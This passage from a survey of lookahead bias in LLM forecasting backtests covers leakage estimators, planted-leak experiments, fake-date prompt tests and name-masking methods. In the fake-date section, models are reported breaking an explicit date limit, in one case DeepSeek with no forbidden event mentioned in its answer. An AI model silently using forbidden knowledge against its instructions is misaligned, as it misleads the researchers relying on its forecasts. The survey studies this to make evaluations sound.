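Zhang and Stadie tested for this by running the usual before-and-after check where it should find nothing. They took five flagship models and questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that gathers questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites together with the crowd's forecast at the time. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff and split them at the median resolution date. If the stated cutoffs are right, no model could have memorized an outcome in either half. They scored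 each forecast by its improvement on the crowd,

*s* = (*c* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

where *c* is the crowd's forecast, *p* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome.

Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, all statistically significant differences. An auditor who mistook the dividing date for the training cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four showed leakage. These differences are not much smaller than the gaps that remained under Li and colleagues' date limit.

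The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period of clean questions, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They think this suggests that the size of the gap depends on how much recency knowledge fades over the period tested. They also think it supports the stated cutoffs, because a model whose training data ran well past its stated date should have stood out in the shared period.

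The evidence for false alarms is more direct than the evidence that recency knowledge is the cause. The mix of questions and the crowd's accuracy may also change over a longer period. None of these causes involves memorizing outcomes, so a drop in accuracy over time is not enough to show that a model memorized them.

### What scores alone can establish

Zhang and Stadie go on to prove that the scores from a backtest cannot settle the matter, however many questions it contains. Let *g* be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution, negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Let *x* be its difficulty, for which the crowd's forecast can stand in. The model's average Brier score on such questions, *m*, then splits into two parts,

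*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

where *m*₀ is the score the model would get from legitimate information alone and *L* is the improvement due to leakage. They assume that *L* is never negative and is zero after the cutoff. They place no restriction on how *m*₀ changes with *g*, because legitimate knowledge may grow or fade with distance from the cutoff in any way. The unknown quantity is the inflation *B*, the average of *L* over questions from before the cutoff.

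After the cutoff, the observed score is *m*₀. Before it, a researcher sees only the difference between *m*₀ and *L*. A score of 0.11 could come from an honest 0.11 with no leakage, or from an honest 0.25 and leakage worth 0.14. Since no Brier score is above 1, all that follows is

0 ≤ *B* ≤ E[1 − *m*(*X*, *G*) | *G* < 0]

where E[… | *G* < 0] means the average over questions that resolved before the cutoff. Every value in this range is consistent with the same data. More questions would give a better estimate of *m*, but they would not narrow the range.

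With an average score of 0.11, *B* can range from 0 to 0.89. The upper end is unrealistic because it would require every honest forecast to be certain and wrong. It is reasonable to assume that honest forecasts would do at least as well as always answering 50%. That lowers the upper bound to 0.14, but the lower bound is still 0, which would mean no leakage.

The proof works because *m*₀ can take any shape, and it undermines findings of steady accuracy as well as findings of a drop after the cutoff. A model might know less about events from three years ago than about recent ones, and memorized outcomes might exactly offset that gap. Its accuracy would then look the same before and after the cutoff, even though memorization had inflated its backtest score.

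### How much a partial memory is worth

To work out where leakage does the most damage, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast *h* to the outcome *y*:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

With *w* = 0.5, an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. This is the earlier example, in which the Brier score fell from 0.36 to 0.09 and half of the signal gave three quarters of the possible gain. In general, the leaked information reduces the error to (1 − *w*) times its honest size. Squaring this gives the improvement,

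*L* = (*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*)

Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full gain, so a model's score can improve considerably even if the model hasn't learned the outcome. A vague association between a candidate's name and victory may be enough.

The first factor in the formula is the honest forecast's Brier score. If the honest forecast for the same event had been 0.9, extracting half of the signal would have improved the score by only 0.0075, compared with 0.27 in the example. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that the training text covered well. This could also explain the difference between geopolitics and business in Li and colleagues' results. The geopolitical outcomes may have been more surprising as well as more widely reported. If so, the same strength of memory would have produced a larger gap.

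The formula leaves out memories that mislead, which would make *w* negative. The proof about the limits of backtest scores doesn't depend on it.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To estimate leakage, a researcher needs outside information about *m*₀ before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie first use the cutoff date itself, in what statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. They assume that legitimate knowledge fades gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the Brier score jumps there, the size of the jump equals the leakage just before the cutoff:

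*J*(*x*) = *m*(*x*, 0⁺) − *m*(*x*, 0⁻) = *L*(*x*, 0⁻)

Here 0⁺ and 0⁻ stand for questions that resolve just after and just before the cutoff.

The jump can be smaller than the leakage earlier in the training period. News takes time to spread across the web and into a training dataset, so the model may have read little about the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are also nearly settled before it, such as who will win an election in which one candidate has a large lead. Paleka and colleagues also warn that the stated cutoff may be a few months too early, in which case a researcher would look for the jump in the wrong place.

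Estimating leakage over the whole training period requires the stronger assumption that a curve fitted to the scores after the cutoff also describes *m*₀ before it. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and the period they chose. For that data, they therefore report only the jump.

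### Comparing with a clean model

Their other method compares the model with a control model that cannot have memorized any of the outcomes, because its training ended before all of the questions resolved. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Let Δ be the rise in a model's average Brier score from questions before the audited model's cutoff to questions after it, adjusted so that both periods have the same mix of questions. Then

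*B* = Δ(audited model) − Δ(control)

Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises by 0.10 after the cutoff and the control's rises by 0.06. The control has not memorized any outcomes, so its rise measures the effect of fading knowledge. The remaining 0.04 estimates *B*. The researcher adds this to the measured Brier score to get a leakage-adjusted score, so 0.11 becomes 0.15. For measures where higher is better, such as the percentage of correct answers, the researcher subtracts the estimate instead.

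The control can be a weaker forecaster overall, because a constant difference between the models cancels out. But its legitimate performance has to change by the same amount as the audited model's. If the control is too weak to benefit from recency knowledge, its performance will change little, and the method will count the drop from the audited model's fading knowledge as leakage. If the control's legitimate performance drops more than the audited model's, the method hides leakage.

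A control that meets both requirements is hard to find. A clean control must have stopped training before the first question resolved. By the time the audited model reaches its own cutoff, the control's knowledge is already months or years old and may be fading at a different rate from the audited model's. Zhang and Stadie similarly rule out training a clean copy of the model, because its knowledge would be too outdated to represent the original.

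### Asking the question in different words

Zhang and Stadie also describe a test that needs neither a cutoff date nor a control model. They ask the same question in several wordings, average the forecasts to reduce random variation, and compare the average with the outcome. A model with a partial memory moves its forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. The events it rates as more likely then happen even more often than it predicts. This makes the covariance between the forecast and the remaining error positive:

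Cov(*p*, *y* − *p*) = *w*(1 − *w*) × E[*c*(1 − *c*)]

The formula assumes that the crowd's forecast *c* is well calibrated and equals the model's honest forecast, and that *w* is the same for every question. The covariance is zero if the model has no memory of the outcomes (*w* = 0) or if it remembers them perfectly (*w* = 1), since perfect memory leaves no error. The covariance can therefore detect partial leakage but cannot measure *B*.

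An underconfident model also produces a positive covariance, even without leakage, while an overconfident one produces a negative covariance that can hide leakage. Zhang and Stadie therefore have to correct the model's confidence first, using questions they know are free of leakage. When they tested Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, they found a significant signal with one correction method but not the other. They had decided beforehand that the result must hold under both, so they treat it as only suggestive.

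### Testing the methods on planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie created leakage themselves so that they could check their methods against a known answer. They further trained two copies of the Qwen3.5 base model on the same Wikipedia text and on news-style documents about questions that had resolved before April 2026. The documents for one model stated the outcomes, while the other model was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, which gave it background but no answers. For each of 988 questions, they planted a randomly chosen number of copies of a document, between 0 and 64.

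The copy without the outcomes beat the original model by 0.036 on these topics. Some of this gain may come from the extra training in general, but the result supports the idea that background knowledge helps even when it doesn't contain the answer.

The copy that had read the outcomes did better still. Its advantage was about 0.01 after one document, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. For questions with no planted documents, the two copies scored about the same. The advantage after 64 documents also grew with difficulty, from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The leakage formula predicted most of these results but overestimated leakage on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read.

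At the artificial cutoff, the copy with the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, and the other copy showed a jump of 0.012. The larger jump appeared at the right date but was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One likely reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean toward "no" on everything. This lowered its scores only a little before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but more afterwards, where "yes" was about twice as common, so the jump grew. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination near the cutoff, which can be larger than the benefit from memorized outcomes.

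The experiment used one base model and trained it heavily on uniform documents. Ordinary training data mentions outcomes in scattered places, so the tendency toward "no" may be weaker with such data. Zhang and Stadie also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers had inserted test questions and answers into a model's original training data. Including sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This shows that the effect can also arise during original training, although the questions tested ordinary knowledge rather than forecasting.

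### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to models whose training data they could not see. The table gives their estimates as Brier scores relative to the crowd, where positive numbers indicate leakage. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparison | Models audited | Estimate | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
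| Jump at the model's own cutoff, relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model |
| Change around July 2025, relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to +0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model |
| Jump at the model's own cutoff, relative to live forecasts by older GPT-5 models | GPT-5.5 | +0.078, significant | not stated |

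Zhang and Stadie describe the five models in the second row as cleared and attribute their apparent advantages to recency alone, which goes beyond their evidence. Before any adjustment, only MiniMax-M3 had a significant advantage on the earlier questions, so the other four had little advantage to explain. The tests could also easily miss an inflation of 0.04, which is as much as sixteen planted documents produced. For Qwen3.5, whose developer gives only a year for the cutoff, July 2025 probably falls inside the training period, and leakage of equal size on both sides of that date would cancel out. Zhang and Stadie acknowledge these last two limits.

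The choice of control affected the results as much as they had warned. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, but it still wasn't significant.

The result for GPT-5.5 is the strongest sign of leakage in a current model. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 submitted before the questions resolved, so these cannot contain memorized outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its stated cutoff in December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The method also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where none should occur, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. The first row's estimate for GPT-5.5, 0.034, was not significant, perhaps because the control models there had memorized some of the same outcomes.

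Zhang and Stadie checked the first method by applying it to programming contest problems, where other researchers had already documented contamination. Success rates fell by an extra 9.0 percentage points at GPT-4o's cutoff and 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and they showed no significant jump at other models' cutoffs. The result for Claude weakened once Zhang and Stadie accounted for problem difficulty.

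### Did the models break the date limit?

Subtracting a human baseline does not remove the objection about recency, because Metaculus users could read the news for every question and their knowledge stayed current across the earlier and later groups. Zhang and Stadie's scores already subtract the crowd's error, and four of their five models still produced false alarms.

The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rules out a difference in difficulty, because both models answered the same questions. Li and colleagues argue that it also rules out recency, because the time between question and resolution was the same for both models. But DeepSeek's training text covered the autumn of 2024, and GPT-5.1's stopped before it. DeepSeek might have done better because it had learned how events were developing that autumn, without having memorized how they ended.

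DeepSeek's Brier score rose by 0.094 from that quarter to the later questions, while GPT-5.1's rose by only 0.006. With GPT-5.1 as a clean control, the difference would put DeepSeek's leakage at about 0.088. This estimate is valid only if the two models' legitimate knowledge became less useful by the same amount. That is doubtful, because DeepSeek had knowledge of that autumn that could become less useful for the later questions, and GPT-5.1 never had it.

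The jumps at each model's own cutoff are better evidence of memorized outcomes, since gradual fading shouldn't produce them. However, a sudden drop and a steep decline over three months can look the same in a quarterly average. Li and colleagues show these jumps for two of their nine models, and the sizes are hard to reconcile with later results. One model appeared to jump by 0.17, but for DeepSeek-V3.1, a close relative, Zhang and Stadie's confidence interval excludes anything above 0.055. The two teams used different questions and prompts, so this doesn't refute the earlier figure, but it is a reason to be cautious about its size.

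Memorizing outcomes and breaking the date limit are separate issues. Zhang and Stadie set no date limit in their prompts, and they count recency knowledge as legitimate because they want to isolate the effect of leaked outcomes. Li and colleagues told the models to use nothing from after January 1, 2023, so DeepSeek was not allowed to use anything it knew about the autumn of 2024, including background information. If it used that information to improve a forecast, it broke the limit even if it had never seen the outcome.

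This makes two of the controls more useful for testing whether a model followed the limit than for testing whether it memorized outcomes. If a model relied only on knowledge from before 2023, its accuracy should not fall at its training cutoff, either suddenly or gradually. Four extra months of training text should not have helped DeepSeek if it followed the limit. Its advantage of 0.068 over GPT-5.1 therefore suggests a violation, whether it remembered the outcomes or only the events leading up to them.

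The overall gap is harder to interpret, because even a model that followed the limit perfectly would probably do better on the earlier questions. Those resolved within about sixteen months of the date limit, while the later ones resolved more than two years after it, and knowledge from 2022 is more useful for forecasting 2023 than 2025. Some of the 52% of the gap that remained under the limit may therefore come from knowledge that the limit allowed, so that figure doesn't measure how much forbidden knowledge the models used. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek avoids this problem because both models had the same questions and the same limit, but it covers only two models and one quarter.

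## Changing the date in the prompt while keeping the data fixed

Two models, or an older and a newer question, always differ in some way unrelated to forbidden knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid this problem by asking the same model the same question twice, with the same statistics and the same date limit, and changing only the dates.

### How the fake date tests work

One prompt is the interest-rate question dated May 15, 2005, with the limit in May 2002. The other gives today's date as February 15, 2030, and asks for the rate a year later. Both set the same limit and supply the same three figures for the interest rate, growth and inflation. The labels on these figures change with the date, so growth in the first quarter of 2005 becomes growth in the last quarter of 2029.

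The model's weights contain no news from 2029 and no interest rate for 2031. With the 2030 date, the model can use only the three figures and what it knows about central banks in general. A model that obeys the limit is in the same position with the 2005 date, because it must ignore everything it learned about the years after 2002. Its forecasts should therefore be the same for both dates. The researchers send each prompt many times and compare the two distributions of forecasts.

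The standard depends partly on what the model would have answered without the forbidden knowledge. That answer can't be observed, so the model's answer to the 2030 prompt is used as a substitute. The forbidden facts are still in the weights, but the false date gives the model no obvious reason to use them.

Two assumptions together imply that the distributions match:

- **Obedience:** the forecast depends only on the supplied statistics and on what the model learned about the world up to the limit.
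- **Indifference to the date:** if two forecasts satisfy the obedience assumption and differ only in their dates, they have the same distribution, as long as both forecast dates are at least three years after the limit.

If the distributions differ, at least one assumption is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Suppose a model ignores everything after 2002 but expects higher interest rates in any year that sounds futuristic. Its two forecasts would differ without any leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev assume that the date itself doesn't affect the forecast, attribute a mismatch to the model's failure to follow the limit, and test their assumption in a separate experiment.

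Neither prompt requires the researchers to know what actually happened. They can run the test on any date and any series of figures, and they don't have to assume that professional forecasts are rational, an assumption Crane and colleagues made in their regression. But the test can only show that forbidden information changed a forecast, not whether it made the forecast more accurate.

### Where to put the limit

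In the example above, the limit falls three years before the real forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev call this version test I. In test II, the limit falls on the real forecast date, as in most backtests, so both prompts forbid knowledge from after May 15, 2005.

Moving the date limit changes how to interpret a difference between forecasts. In test II, a model given the 2005 date may use that spring's speeches and news reports. With the 2030 date, the newest information it may use is almost 25 years old. A model that follows the limit perfectly could therefore give two different forecasts, and the difference would be a sign of context bias.

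Test II isolates context bias only for a model that obeys the limit, so the researchers run test I first. If a model fails test I, a mismatch in test II could come from lookahead bias, context bias or both.

A model can fail test I, which Eliseev and Seleznev describe as a test for lookahead bias, without knowing anything about the future. The forbidden period begins three years before the forecast date, so a model forecasting from November 2008 breaks the limit if it uses that autumn's banking crisis, which every human forecaster at the time knew about. In an ordinary backtest, only information from after November 2008 would give the model an unfair advantage. Test I is therefore better evidence of whether a model follows the limit than of whether it has lookahead bias.

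### The results across 80 dates

The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open models from 2025 that answer without a long reasoning stage. Each model predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate, consumer price inflation and GDP growth one year ahead, from 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025. For inflation and growth, the prompts used the figures as first published, which excluded later revisions. The researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt, for a total of 144,000 per test.

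For each date, the researchers measured the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the answers with the real date are 1% or lower, compared with 20% of the answers with the fake date, the gap at 1% is 70 percentage points. To find out whether chance could produce such a gap, they pooled the 200 answers and, 10,000 times, shuffled them into two groups of 100 and measured the gap again. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the original.

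With 80 dates, a few small p-values would appear by chance, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies the smallest p-value by 80. Every model still failed both tests on every indicator. The largest corrected p-value in test I was 0.008, the smallest possible with 10,000 shuffles, which cannot give an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0001. With a million shuffles for the November 2008 statistics, the largest corrected value fell to 0.00008.

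The corrected result shows only that the forecasts differed on at least one of the 80 dates, so one unusual quarter would be enough for a model to fail. For test II, Eliseev and Seleznev also list the p-value for every date. The table counts the dates with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about four such dates in each cell.

| Model | Interest rate | Inflation | GDP growth |
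|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 Instruct | 66 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 69 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 69 of 80 |

The date in the prompt affected forecasts in most quarters, and the differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. From 2010 to 2012, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero. Interest rate forecasts made with the real date were almost always near zero too, while those made with the fake date were often higher.

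For Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, the interest rate forecasts had a p-value of 1.000 on eight dates, four in 2009 and four from May 2020 to February 2021. The rate was already zero on those dates and the economy was weak, so nearly every forecast from both prompts was probably zero. A model that remembered the whole period would also have passed on those dates.

Some responses, mostly from Qwen3, contained 0.0 or "N/A" instead of a forecast, with lack of data given as the reason. The researchers kept these responses because there were few. If a model produced more of them with one date than with the other, this would appear in the test as a difference in its forecasts.

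### November 2008 and May 2021

To see why the forecasts differed, Eliseev and Seleznev read random samples of 20 answers for two sets of statistics, both with weak growth and high inflation. In November 2008, the interest rate was 1.0%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. In May 2021, the figures were 0.0%, 0.4% and 4.2%. The table shows the example answers they published from test I.

| Model | Interest rate, dated 2008 | Interest rate, dated 2030 | GDP growth, dated 2021 | GDP growth, dated 2030 |
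|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 Instruct | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | −0.8% |

Weak growth is a reason to cut interest rates, and high inflation is a reason to raise them. All three models put more weight on inflation when the prompt was dated 2030, but predicted a cut when it was dated 2008. The Federal Reserve did cut the rate to zero in December 2008 and left it there throughout 2009.

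The limit for the 2008 statistics was November 2005, and Kimi-K2's output plainly broke it by stating that share prices had fallen 40% from their 2007 peaks and that a spike in oil prices had already reversed. Qwen3's output repeatedly stated that it could not use knowledge from after 2005, and gave the collapse of Lehman Brothers as an example of such knowledge.

DeepSeek's answer mentions no forbidden event, so someone who read only this answer would have no reason to object. DeepSeek wrote that growth of 0.8% could mean a recession and that this risk mattered more than inflation. But with the 2030 date, it called the same figures "stagflation-lite" and wrote that a rate of 1.0% was probably too low for such high inflation. Li and colleagues had no such comparison when they suspected that a ceasefire forecast relied on a remembered outcome, even though it mentioned no forbidden event. One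 pair of answers could differ by chance, but across the 100 answers to each prompt the difference was significant for all three models.

The 2021 answers follow the same pattern. When the prompt gave the real date, the models treated weak growth as the start of a recovery from the pandemic, although the limit on their information was May 2018. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the pandemic openly, while Qwen3 usually mentioned it as something it was not allowed to use.

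Most of the forbidden information in these answers comes from the three years between the limit and the forecast date. Only a few answers mention anything later. The researchers suspect that knowledge of later events also influenced the answers without being mentioned, but they leave testing this to tools that examine a model's internal workings.

Test II produced a clearer case of information from the future. Both the limit and the real forecast date were August 15, 2008, and Qwen3 had to forecast inflation for July 2009. Oil prices had peaked a month earlier, but according to Eliseev and Seleznev, neither futures prices nor analysts' reports made their later course obvious. Qwen3 nevertheless based its forecast partly on a sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". It predicted inflation of 2.1% and considered deflation unlikely, but consumer prices fell by about 2% in the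 year to July 2009. The researchers found other answers that used future information but did not count them.

### What a failure or a pass can mean

A model might fail test I because it confuses the two dates in the prompt. If it is told that today is November 15, 2008, and that it must ignore everything after November 15, 2005, it might treat the later date as the limit. Kimi-K2's answer supports this explanation, since it begins with "the facts available as of November 15, 2008". Such a model has still used forbidden information, but it might obey a simpler prompt. In test II the two dates are the same, so the model cannot confuse them. The models also failed test II, but the recent background that the limit allows there could explain that failure.

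A model might also follow the limit with the real date and break it with the fake one, in which case the mismatch would come from the prompt that was supposed to be clean. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by searching the answers with fake dates for words such as "covid". Such words were almost absent from answers based on statistics from before May 2020, and most of the exceptions were statements that the model could not use the information. In earlier trials with a milder prohibition, some answers with fake dates did refer to events after the limit.

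A word search can miss less obvious leaks. With a 2005 limit and the 2030 date, DeepSeek referred to the Federal Reserve's typical inflation target of 2%, which the Federal Reserve did not formally adopt until 2012. Many economists already assumed something similar in 2005, so the reference doesn't prove leakage. But if later knowledge affected the answers to both prompts equally, the test would not detect it. This is one reason Eliseev and Seleznev warn against drawing strong conclusions from a pass. For example, a model could pass by consistently ignoring only events from a year or more after the stated limit.

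A model can also reach nearly the same forecast from different information. In test II, Kimi-K2's inflation forecasts based on the May 2021 statistics did not differ significantly between the two dates (p = 0.398). In the published example with the real date, it discussed used-car prices, shipping delays and government stimulus, and forecast 3.1%. With the fake date, it reasoned from the three figures and forecast 3.2%. The limit allowed all the background in the first answer, so Kimi-K2 did not break it. But test II is supposed to detect reliance on such background, and it failed to do so for the May 2021 statistics.

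### Are the models indifferent to the date?

To check the indifference assumption, the researchers needed a limit that the models could not break. They chose August 15, 2025, close to the models' release dates, because the weights could contain little or nothing from after that date. They then presented the statistics from five past dates, including November 2008, as current on a series of dates up to 2035. They compared the forecasts for each date with those for February 2030. If the date alone had no effect, low p-values should have been no more common than high ones.

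Low p-values were more common than they would be under the assumption, so it is not strictly true. The researchers looked more closely at dates from August 2028 onward. They flagged a combination of model, indicator and statistics if at least 10% of its p-values were 0.001 or lower. Of the 15 combinations for each model, they flagged none for Kimi-K2, three for DeepSeek and seven for Qwen3.

For all three of DeepSeek's flagged combinations and three of Qwen3's, changing one future date to another had a much smaller effect than changing the real date to the fake one. In two of Qwen3's other combinations, the GDP forecasts depended on the month in the prompt. The original tests compared forecasts from May, August and November with forecasts from February 2030, so this seasonal pattern could have caused some of Qwen3's failures. The researchers repeated test I for Qwen3's GDP forecasts with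 the same month in both prompts and still found large differences.

Qwen3's last two flagged combinations used the statistics from February 2025. For both, changing one future date to another had about as much effect as changing the real date to the fake one. The real date was only a few months before Qwen3's release, so the model had little later information to leak.

This check makes it unlikely that sensitivity to dates explains the overall result, but it is not enough to interpret a small difference on a single date, especially for Qwen3. It also compares only future dates, so it cannot rule out that a model treats all past dates differently from all future ones for some reason unrelated to what it remembers.

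With the real date, all three models forecast lower growth from the 2008 statistics and higher growth from the 2021 statistics, although the figures themselves were similar. A general habit of treating past dates differently would not explain why the forecasts moved in opposite directions, but knowledge of a recession and a recovery would.

### Masking names instead of changing dates

A fake date doesn't always hide the period. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model might recognize a historical episode from the statistics alone and use what it remembers to fill in the missing background. Its two forecasts would then agree because it had identified the period both times.

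Economists run a similar test by giving a model the same company news with and without the company's name and checking whether its answer changes. Most of these experiments set no date limit, so they test whether the model's knowledge of the company affects its answer, not whether the model obeys an instruction.

In an early example, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. In a second version, they replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for headlines they collected from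 the web and for Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

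Masking raised the returns on headlines from the training period, although it should have reduced them if GPT-3.5 had profited from remembered share prices. Glasserman and Lin attribute the rise to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the headline. They assume that lookahead bias can only raise returns, so they conclude that distraction outweighed it. The experiment measures only the combined effect, so lookahead bias could still have been substantial.

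One of their examples also casts doubt on that assumption. When Pfizer announced that it would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the original headline bad for Allergan and the masked one good. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal failed six months later and the shares fell 15%. Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5's rating of the original headline drew on training data about the failure. If so, forbidden information affected the rating and led to a losing trade.

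They also suggest that most of the distraction during the training period came from knowledge of the future, because the difference between original and masked headlines was no longer significant after that period. The Thomson Reuters figures don't support this, since the advantage of masking was about 3 basis points a day during the training period and 6 afterwards. The later figure is less certain because it covers only 314 trading days, compared with about 1,700 for the earlier one.

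### Whether masking hides the company

Glasserman and Lin did not test whether GPT-3.5 could identify the companies in the masked headlines. One headline reports that the game Halo Infinite will not launch with the new "Blahblahblah", which anyone familiar with the game would recognize as Microsoft's Xbox. Later researchers asked models to identify masked companies, with mixed results.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, examined two common ways to anonymize earnings-call transcripts. In one, software replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders. In the other, a language model masks the identifying terms and paraphrases the surrounding text. They caution that masking may protect less than researchers intend, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can often work out companies and dates from context.

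Masking hid the company far better in another setting. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a stock-trading benchmark that hides which company and date the data comes from. Ten leading models tried to identify them in 200 cases. With five guesses, the best model named the right stock 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of cases. These rates are close to those of random guessing.

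As with any recall test, a low identification rate doesn't rule out an effect from the model's knowledge. A model may fail to name a company and still associate the text with rising or falling share prices. Models can also recognize who a text is about without being asked. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how models identify people in anonymized text, cites research in which models worked out identities during ordinary analysis.

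Another approach, like the fake date tests, replaces real details with false ones. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping names and other details between similar documents. The text still reads naturally, and the model can no longer use those details to connect it with the real events. But if a company's name is swapped, what the model knows about the substitute company may influence it instead.

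### What masking removes besides the future

Even perfect masking would not make the comparison easy to interpret, because a company's identity is often legitimate information. Wu and colleagues give the example of an announcement of 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking turns both announcements into the same sentence about an unnamed firm and an unknown number of employees.

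Wu and colleagues measured this loss on calls from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model could not have remembered the outcomes. They asked it how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded, then compared its answers with actual downgrades over the next twelve months. The original transcripts gave better predictions than either masked version, and the masked-text scores added no significant information beyond the original-text scores. Masking must therefore have removed useful information that the model was allowed to use.

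Part of the loss occurred because the model cited different passages as evidence, but according to Wu and colleagues, about 60% occurred because it cited the same passage and assessed the risk differently. They conclude that worse performance after masking is not by itself a sign that the original performance depended on leakage.

They also tested for lookahead bias by adding calls from November 2022 to October 2023, before the training cutoff. If the model had used remembered downgrades, its scores should have predicted downgrades better for these earlier calls. They found no significant difference. However, the twelve months after each of these calls ended after the cutoff. For calls from the summer of 2023, most of that period came after the cutoff, so the model had few outcomes to remember. A fairer test would use calls from at least a year before the cutoff, so that the training data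 could have covered all twelve months.

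## Changing facts in the source the model was told to use

A source limit is in one respect easier to test than a date limit. Researchers can change a document before giving it to the model, but they can't easily change what the model learned about 2006.

Suppose a researcher gives a model several passages about the Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, tells it to use nothing else, and asks when the Games took place. The model answers 2016. That year is in both the passages and the model's weights, so the answer could have come from either. The researcher then replaces 2016 with 2029 throughout the passages and asks again. If the model now answers 2029, it took the year from the passages, whereas if it still answers 2016, it took the year from its weights, provided the edit left no trace of the true date.

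Researchers need to change facts in the source, a method called *counterfactual substitution*, because a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model used the source. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers that cite their sources. On ASQA, one of its sets of factual questions, ChatGPT produced 40.4% of the expected short answers when given five Wikipedia passages and 38.3% when given none.

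Whether a model follows a limit depends on how it would answer if its forbidden knowledge were different and the permitted information stayed the same. Substitution instead changes the permitted passages and leaves the model's knowledge the same, because researchers can edit the passages but not the weights. When the passages contain the requested fact, the model must report their version under both approaches, whatever it remembers.

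### Early tests without a source limit

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the method for models trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. In their main example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

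They used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarized the results as a memorization ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that repeat the original fact and *p*ₛ is the share that give the substitute. Answers that match neither drop out. Models trained on search-engine questions repeated the original fact in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million weights to 11 billion.

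The training method made a large difference. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained to answer from several passages at once.

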